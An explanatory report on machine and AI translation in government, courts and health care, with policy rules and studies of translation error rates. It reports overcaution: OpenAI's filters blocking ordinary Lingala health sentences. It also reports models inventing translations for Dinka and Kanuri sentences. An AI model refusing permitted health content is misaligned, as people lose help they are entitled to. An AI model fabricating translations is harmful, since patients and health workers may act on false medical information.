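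In May 2026, the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada issued a binding instruction, the *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, which makes GCtranslate the default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review the output for high-impact texts, such as those meant for the public or for ministers. For all other texts, the notice strongly recommends a review to ensure equal quality in both languages. The office will reassess the policy within two years.

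The review requirement depends on having enough translators. The bureau plans to cut 339 jobs, not all of them translators' jobs, over five years by not replacing people who leave, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The bureau's plan cites falling demand as departments turn to free online services and AI tools. The department's spokesperson, Mario Morneau, said the final number could vary and the bureau would keep the staff it needs for high-quality work.

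The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, the union that opposes the plan, points out that more than 90% of federal translations go from English to French. Any decline in quality would therefore mostly affect French speakers, and the English-speaking writers would often have trouble noticing it. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, accepts that AI can be useful for translation but says a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

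### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Canada's policy names a particular AI tool and specifies when a person must check its output. Many older rules don't mention machine translation, but they limit its use by making someone responsible for the result or by setting a standard the translation must meet.

| Setting | What the rule requires | What it means for machine translation |
|---|---|---|
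| US immigration courts | A translator must certify in writing that they are competent and that the English version is true and accurate to the best of their abilities | Software cannot sign, but a competent person can check its draft and sign |
| Criminal cases in the EU (Directive 2010/64/EU) | Suspects who do not know the language must get translations of essential documents, such as the charges, that are good enough for a fair trial | The directive judges the quality of the result and does not forbid software |
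| Asylum cases in the EU (AI Act, 2024) | Systems that help officials examine applications count as high-risk | Translating initial documents may fall outside this category |

A certificate from the translator is a strong safeguard if the person who signs it has compared the whole translation with the original, but it offers little protection if they only skimmed the English, because a change like "I" to "we" is hard to notice in fluent English. Applicants who cannot read English cannot tell which kind of check they got.

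The European exception is based on the AI Act's preamble, which gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that poses little risk to the later assessment. This is reasonable if an official uses the translation to decide which caseworker should get a file. It is much less convincing if the caseworker relies on the same translation to judge whether the applicant is telling the truth, because the system may have removed or altered a fact that matters to that judgment.

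### When the alternative is no translation

Strict rules have a drawback, because a professional is often unavailable. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, points out that police officers cannot expect to get an interpreter on demand and that turning to Google Translate seems sensible. Before GCtranslate's trial began, The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reported that Canadian federal staff were also using insecure free tools to translate potentially sensitive documents. For many of those documents, a ban on GCtranslate would probably send staff back to the free tools rather than to a translator.

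The strength of this argument depends on who is harmed when there is no translation. Someone who needs to report a crime or ask about a benefit is usually better off with an imperfect translation than with none, as long as both sides know it may be wrong and can ask again. But a driver whom the police want to search loses nothing if no translation app is available. Without a reliable translation, the driver cannot give valid consent, so the officer must find another legal ground for the search or let the driver go.

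Police can also easily prepare requests for consent in advance, because officers ask for much the same thing every time. A professional can translate the request once, along with a statement that the driver may refuse, and the police can print it. The judge in *Ramirez-Mendoza* said the gold standard appears to be an accurately translated form that the driver reads and signs. The form also provides a record, which would have let Murguia answer the unresolved question.

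Nobody can translate an asylum seeker's story in advance. Applicants need an English version to file their claim, and many cannot afford a professional translator, so a machine draft may be the only practical way to begin. If a bilingual helper reads the English statement back in the applicant's language before the applicant signs it, the applicant can point out errors, such as a "we" that should have been "I".

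## Health information and medical instructions

Patients usually read their discharge instructions at home, with no nurse to ask. A translation must preserve doses, negations and warnings as exactly as a court interpreter preserves testimony. Court interpreters aren't allowed to explain difficult terms, but medical translators often should, because patients can't follow instructions they don't understand.

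Plain wording can also make machine translation more accurate. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016) found that Google's translations of "Stop smoking" got full marks in Spanish and Chinese, while sentences that required a higher reading level scored lower. Google has since replaced the system the study tested, but short, direct sentences still leave less room for error.

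Software can also simplify medical text, but this carries its own risks. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a study from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in which language models rewrote medical reports for patients. Oversimplification, invented clinical details and incoherent passages remained a problem. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, suggest having an LLM simplify a doctor's English notes first, then translate them with a second prompt. The doctor can then check the simplified English. If the model simplifies and translates in one step, it may drop a warning, and the omission may be visible only in a language the doctor can't read.

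### One discharge instruction, with three errors

Suppose a patient has just started taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. The English instructions are: "Take one tablet once a day. Do not take ibuprofen. Go to the emergency department immediately if your stools turn black." Ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, and black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach.

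| Error | Translation, shown in English | What the patient might do |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Take one tablet once a day **if needed**. | Skip the tablet on days when they feel well, and risk a clot |
| Omission of "do not" | Take ibuprofen. | Take both drugs, and risk serious bleeding |
| Softened warning | **See your doctor** if your stools turn black. | Wait days for an appointment while they bleed |

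All three translations read like ordinary medical advice. "If needed" is common in instructions for painkillers, so a system could easily add it. Dropping the whole sentence about ibuprofen would be less dangerous than dropping "do not", but the patient might still take some for a headache. Even a word left in English can cause harm, because a Spanish speaker could read *once* as "eleven".

A mistranslation that softens a warning may keep patients from getting help, though it is the easiest kind to excuse because it still tells them to. A scoring guide for a study at Seattle Children's Hospital includes a real case in which the translation changed "lethargy" to "excessive sleeping" in an instruction telling parents when to call the doctor. The guide classes the effect on care as unclear, but parents who expect a child to sleep a lot after an operation might not call.

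A translator could also help the patient by using an everyday word for "stools" and adding the brand name under which ibuprofen is sold in the patient's home country. Both changes make the English meaning clearer without altering it. But if the brand name is wrong, the patient may avoid a safe painkiller and take the dangerous one.

### Early tests of Google Translate

In a 2019 study by Elaine Khoong and colleagues, professional translators checked Google's Spanish and Chinese translations of emergency department discharge instructions. They found inaccuracies in 8% of the Spanish translations and 19% of the Chinese ones. They judged 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones potentially harmful, according to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021). Khoong's team concluded that the translations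 could accompany written English instructions, with a warning about possible errors, but not replace them.

To test what ordinary readers would understand, Taira and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 20 common instructions into seven languages. They recruited 20 bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care or as professional linguists, to read the translations in their native language and explain in English what they meant. Their explanations matched the original meaning in 330 of 400 readings, or 82.5%. The rate was highest for Spanish (94%) and lowest for Armenian (55%), although the Armenian figure comes from only two people reading the same 20 instructions.

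The volunteers lost the meaning in 6% of Spanish readings and 18% of Chinese readings, close to the results from Khoong's professional translators. But the volunteers had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years and could read English as well as the language of the translation, so a recent immigrant who reads only Armenian might understand less.

Some of the errors were so absurd that a reader would notice them. In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. A Chinese error was more dangerous because it was more plausible. The original English instruction was to stop taking Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, because the level was too high. The translation replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean", so a patient could reasonably stop eating soy and keep taking the drug.

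### AI against professional translators

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued in 2023 and 2024. Professionals and Microsoft's NMT system each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital had preferred NMT to an LLM, partly because its staff worried about hallucinations.

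The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators scored both versions of each section without knowing which was which, and pediatricians settled cases where the clinical effect was unclear. The researchers called an error "clinically impactful" if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. In one example, a warning to check the position of a feeding tube became a warning about a "test tube".

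The table gives the share of sections, and of complete instructions, that contained at least one such error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Complete instructions, AI | Complete instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

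The professional translations did surprisingly badly, with a clinically impactful error in more than half of the Chinese instructions. The raters may have been strict, and only one person scored each section. However, the same person scored both versions of each section, so the comparison between AI and professionals is more reliable than the error rates.

The rate for complete instructions matters most to a patient, who has to follow all of them. If each section has a probability p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the probability of at least one error in n sections is:

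1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors occur independently in 7% of sections, an instruction with four sections has a 25% chance of containing at least one error, close to the 24% found for AI translations into Spanish. The AI and the professionals each had errors in ten Spanish sections, but the professionals' errors fell in only four of the 34 instructions, compared with eight for the AI. That difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

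### Any error, changed meaning and possible harm

Reports of these studies often refer simply to "accuracy", which can mean several things. A grammatical error may leave the meaning intact, and a change in meaning may be harmless, such as a slightly wrong name for a hospital department.

Martos and colleagues did not publish the number of flawed sections, but their average scores for fluency and meaning are enough to calculate a minimum. Spanish AI translations averaged 3.82 out of 5 for fluency, which is 1.18 points below perfect. The lowest possible score is 1, so a single section can lose at most 4 points, and at least 29% of sections must have had some flaw in fluency. The same calculation for meaning gives at least 13%.

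| Study | Language | Any error | Inaccurate or changed meaning | Possible effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoong and colleagues | Spanish | Not given | 8% | 2% potentially harmful |
| Khoong and colleagues | Chinese | Not given | 19% | 8% potentially harmful |
| Taira and colleagues | Spanish | Not given | 6% | No rate given |
| Taira and colleagues | Chinese | Not given | 18% | No rate given |
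| Martos and colleagues | Spanish | At least 29% | At least 13% | 7% clinically impactful |
| Martos and colleagues | Chinese | At least 52% | At least 42% | 52% clinically impactful |

The Chinese results from 2019 and 2025 are not comparable, so the much worse results in 2025 don't show that translation declined. Martos and colleagues counted errors that might only delay care, and they scored sections that usually contained several sentences. They used instructions that families had received, whereas Taira and colleagues used 20 common phrases. Hospitals choosing a system should therefore test it on their own paperwork.

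### What the LLM studies add

The studies of LLMs are encouraging but small. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four sets of instructions, each translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators who did not know which tool produced each text found nothing potentially harmful in ChatGPT-4's output. Copilot and Google Translate each had potentially harmful wording in two of the four Albanian texts and one of the four Portuguese texts, often because of mistranslated abbreviations.

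ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in 12 translations, but that is too few to show it was safe. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of producing 12 without one. The three tools' average quality scores were also close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5. None of the Vietnamese texts seemed harmful, but Wu and colleagues cite another study of instructions for children's surgery that found ChatGPT's error rate in Vietnamese unacceptably high.

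A 2025 study by Kong and colleagues found that translation accuracy varied by language. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, reports that more than 90% of the sentences ChatGPT-4 and Google translated into Spanish and Chinese in the study had no error that could affect a patient's understanding or the clinical instructions. In Russian, the figure was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, and up to 6% of complete instructions contained a potentially harmful error.

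*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet on 100 sets of instructions. Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. This agrees with the Seattle results and makes Spanish the language with the strongest case for using AI. Newer models have replaced all the LLMs in these studies and may do better, but their translations still need checking language by language.

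### Translation in an epidemic

In an epidemic, health workers may have to communicate in languages for which hospitals have no translators and models have little training text. Bansal and colleagues tested seven systems in May and June 2026 on 2,100 sentences, most of them about COVID-19, in 36 languages. They called a system usable for a language if its translations scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. They called it borderline if it met only one of these thresholds.

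| Languages | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Nine widely used languages, including Arabic, French, Hindi and Swahili | Usable for all nine | Usable for all nine |
| Eight other Asian languages, including Bengali and Urdu | Usable for all eight | Usable for Burmese, Malay and Tagalog, borderline for the rest |
| 19 languages that aid groups considered a priority, including Dinka, Hausa and Somali | Usable for 13 with Gemini, the system that passed most often | Usable for Khmer and Lingala, at best borderline for the rest |

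Systems did worst when translating from English into the priority languages, which is what an English-speaking health worker needs to give advice. Google Translate, the older kind of system, still scored best here for most languages, and LLMs were generally not competitive for languages with little training text.

The four people who rated translations into English used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the reader would get the necessary information with some effort. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

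| From | Average score | Usable sentences | Sentences with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 98% to 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya | 3.7 | 85% | 7% |
| Lingala | 3.6 | 81% | 7% |
| Dinka | 1.8 | 19% to 33% | 38% to 60% |

(The ranges show how much the four people differed when they rated the same sentences.)

A translation system can pass automatic tests for a language and still make many serious errors. Microsoft's translations from Lingala counted as usable on both automatic measures, but 7% of the translated sentences got the lowest grade, for incomprehensible or misleading output. At that rate, a 20-sentence conversation would probably contain at least one such sentence.

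Dinka and Kanuri translations were far worse, especially in medical conversations. In many cases, a model's output for all 104 conversational sentences was invented. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence that mentioned a patient's history of diabetes as a question about the name the patient had been given "in the sugar". A doctor would at least recognize that as nonsense. Another Dinka passage stated that the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend coveralls against COVID-19. Gemini translated this as a statement that the WHO had not approved masks, which a reader could easily believe and repeat.

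Gemini's translations of Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language, were somewhat better, but medical terms were still unreliable. Several sentences about a fever became sentences about a frog. A doctor who noticed the pattern could correct for it. But GPT-4o turned "since you have a fever" into "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray", which gives no hint that the patient is ill.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, often explaining that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. A refusal is more useful to a health worker than an invented translation, because it shows that they need an interpreter. OpenAI's content filters were less helpful, blocking 27% to 28% of the Lingala sentences even though these contained ordinary health information and GPT-5.4's remaining translations were often good enough to understand.

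A system that works today may also get worse. Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. Aid organizations therefore need to repeat their tests and test each language separately. Bansal and colleagues report that some emergency managers have judged Google Translate as a whole by checking only the language a colleague happened to speak.

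### Health campaigns that change the message on purpose

Organizers of a public health campaign have more time than emergency department staff, so they can decide in advance what a translator may change. If a diabetes leaflet advises eating smaller portions of pasta, for example, they could replace pasta with rice for readers who rarely eat pasta. If the leaflet also gives the carbohydrate per portion, that figure has to change too, and a dietitian should supply the new one. A translation system that swapped the foods by itself could leave the pasta figure in place.

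The same approach can apply to behavior that matters much more to people than their choice of food. During the West African Ebola epidemic, funerals spread the disease because mourners washed and touched the dead. In 2014, the WHO published a protocol for "safe and dignified" burials, which involved families and clergy and gave separate instructions for Christian and Muslim funerals. For Muslims, it replaced washing the body with a dry ablution, which changed the ritual without weakening the protection against infection.

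Such changes pass the test for legitimate adaptation because the health authority is both the author and the client. It can write a translation brief that lists what must stay the same, such as doses, age limits, warning signs and every "do not", and leaves translators free to choose the examples, pictures and form of address. If an LLM translates the text, someone who reads both languages still has to check the fixed items.

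Organizers can then test the draft by asking people from the intended audience to explain the message and say what they would do. Lopez and colleagues recommend consulting patient advisory boards and using the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, which rates how easy a text is to understand and act on. A clear leaflet with the wrong dose could do well on these tests, so they cannot replace comparing the translation with the original.

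### The US requirement for human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on machine translation in 2024. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

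- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Discharge instructions will nearly always qualify as "critical text". Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that HHS justified the post-editing requirement by citing research that had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Some of the studies were already old.

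The review requirement was still in force in July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended protection to gender identity. HHS confirmed in a Federal Register (2026) notice that the other provisions remained in effect. On July 23, 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending liability for unintentional discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which also affects language access. Because Title VI is a separate law, the change did not repeal the review requirement, but it may reduce the legal pressure on hospitals to provide translations at all.

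The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained the language rules in a 2024 letter to health providers, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. According to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a hospital in an urgent situation may provide a machine translation before a translator reviews it, as long as the hospital warns that it may contain errors and has it reviewed as soon as practicable. The review helps only if the hospital can still reach the patient when the reviewer finds a mistake.

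### When review means no translation

The main objection to the requirement is that patients leave before a translator is available. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more often takes several days. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. The regulation requires language services to be "accurate and timely", and a hospital with too few translators may be unable to meet both standards.

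Patients who aren't given a translation may get one elsewhere. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, a study of 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers, found that they used translation software or asked their children and other relatives to translate medical information. A hospital that avoids machine translation out of caution therefore doesn't necessarily protect patients from machine errors, and its staff may never see the translations patients use.

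This objection is much stronger for Spanish than for Somali. In Seattle, unreviewed machine translations into Spanish had about as many clinically impactful errors as professional ones, so waiting days for a review might do more harm than good. In Somali, 33 of the 34 machine-translated instructions contained such an error. Giving these to families could be worse than giving them nothing in writing, because families would have reason to trust instructions from the hospital.

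Lopez and colleagues want to keep human review for now but revise the regulation to specify when a hospital may use machine translation without it. They suggest starting with the languages and document types that a system translates well, and expanding as evidence accumulates. Hospitals would need good evidence for each exception, and 34 sets of instructions from one children's hospital are not enough. Automatic scores may not be sufficient evidence either. CU Anschutz describes a 2026 study of cases in which these scores differed from human reviewers' judgments of Spanish discharge instructions translated by an LLM.

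Review can also fail if the translator trusts the machine too much. Lopez and colleagues suggest occasionally asking reviewers to justify leaving a sentence unchanged. This takes time but makes it harder to approve a fluent page after a glance.

For patients who can't wait, Taira and colleagues recommend providing the English instructions and having a qualified interpreter, often available by phone, translate them aloud. The patient then explains the instructions back, a method called teach-back, so the clinician can correct any misunderstanding before the patient leaves. The patient still goes home without a written version in their own language, which is a serious drawback for anyone with several medicines to remember.

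Hospitals could have professionals prepare many of those written versions in advance, as with police consent forms. In the Seattle study, 27 of the 34 sets of instructions consisted entirely of standard text that doctors reuse. Translating this text early would give the hospital's translators more time for sentences that a doctor writes for one patient, such as one that changes a dose or warns about a particular drug.
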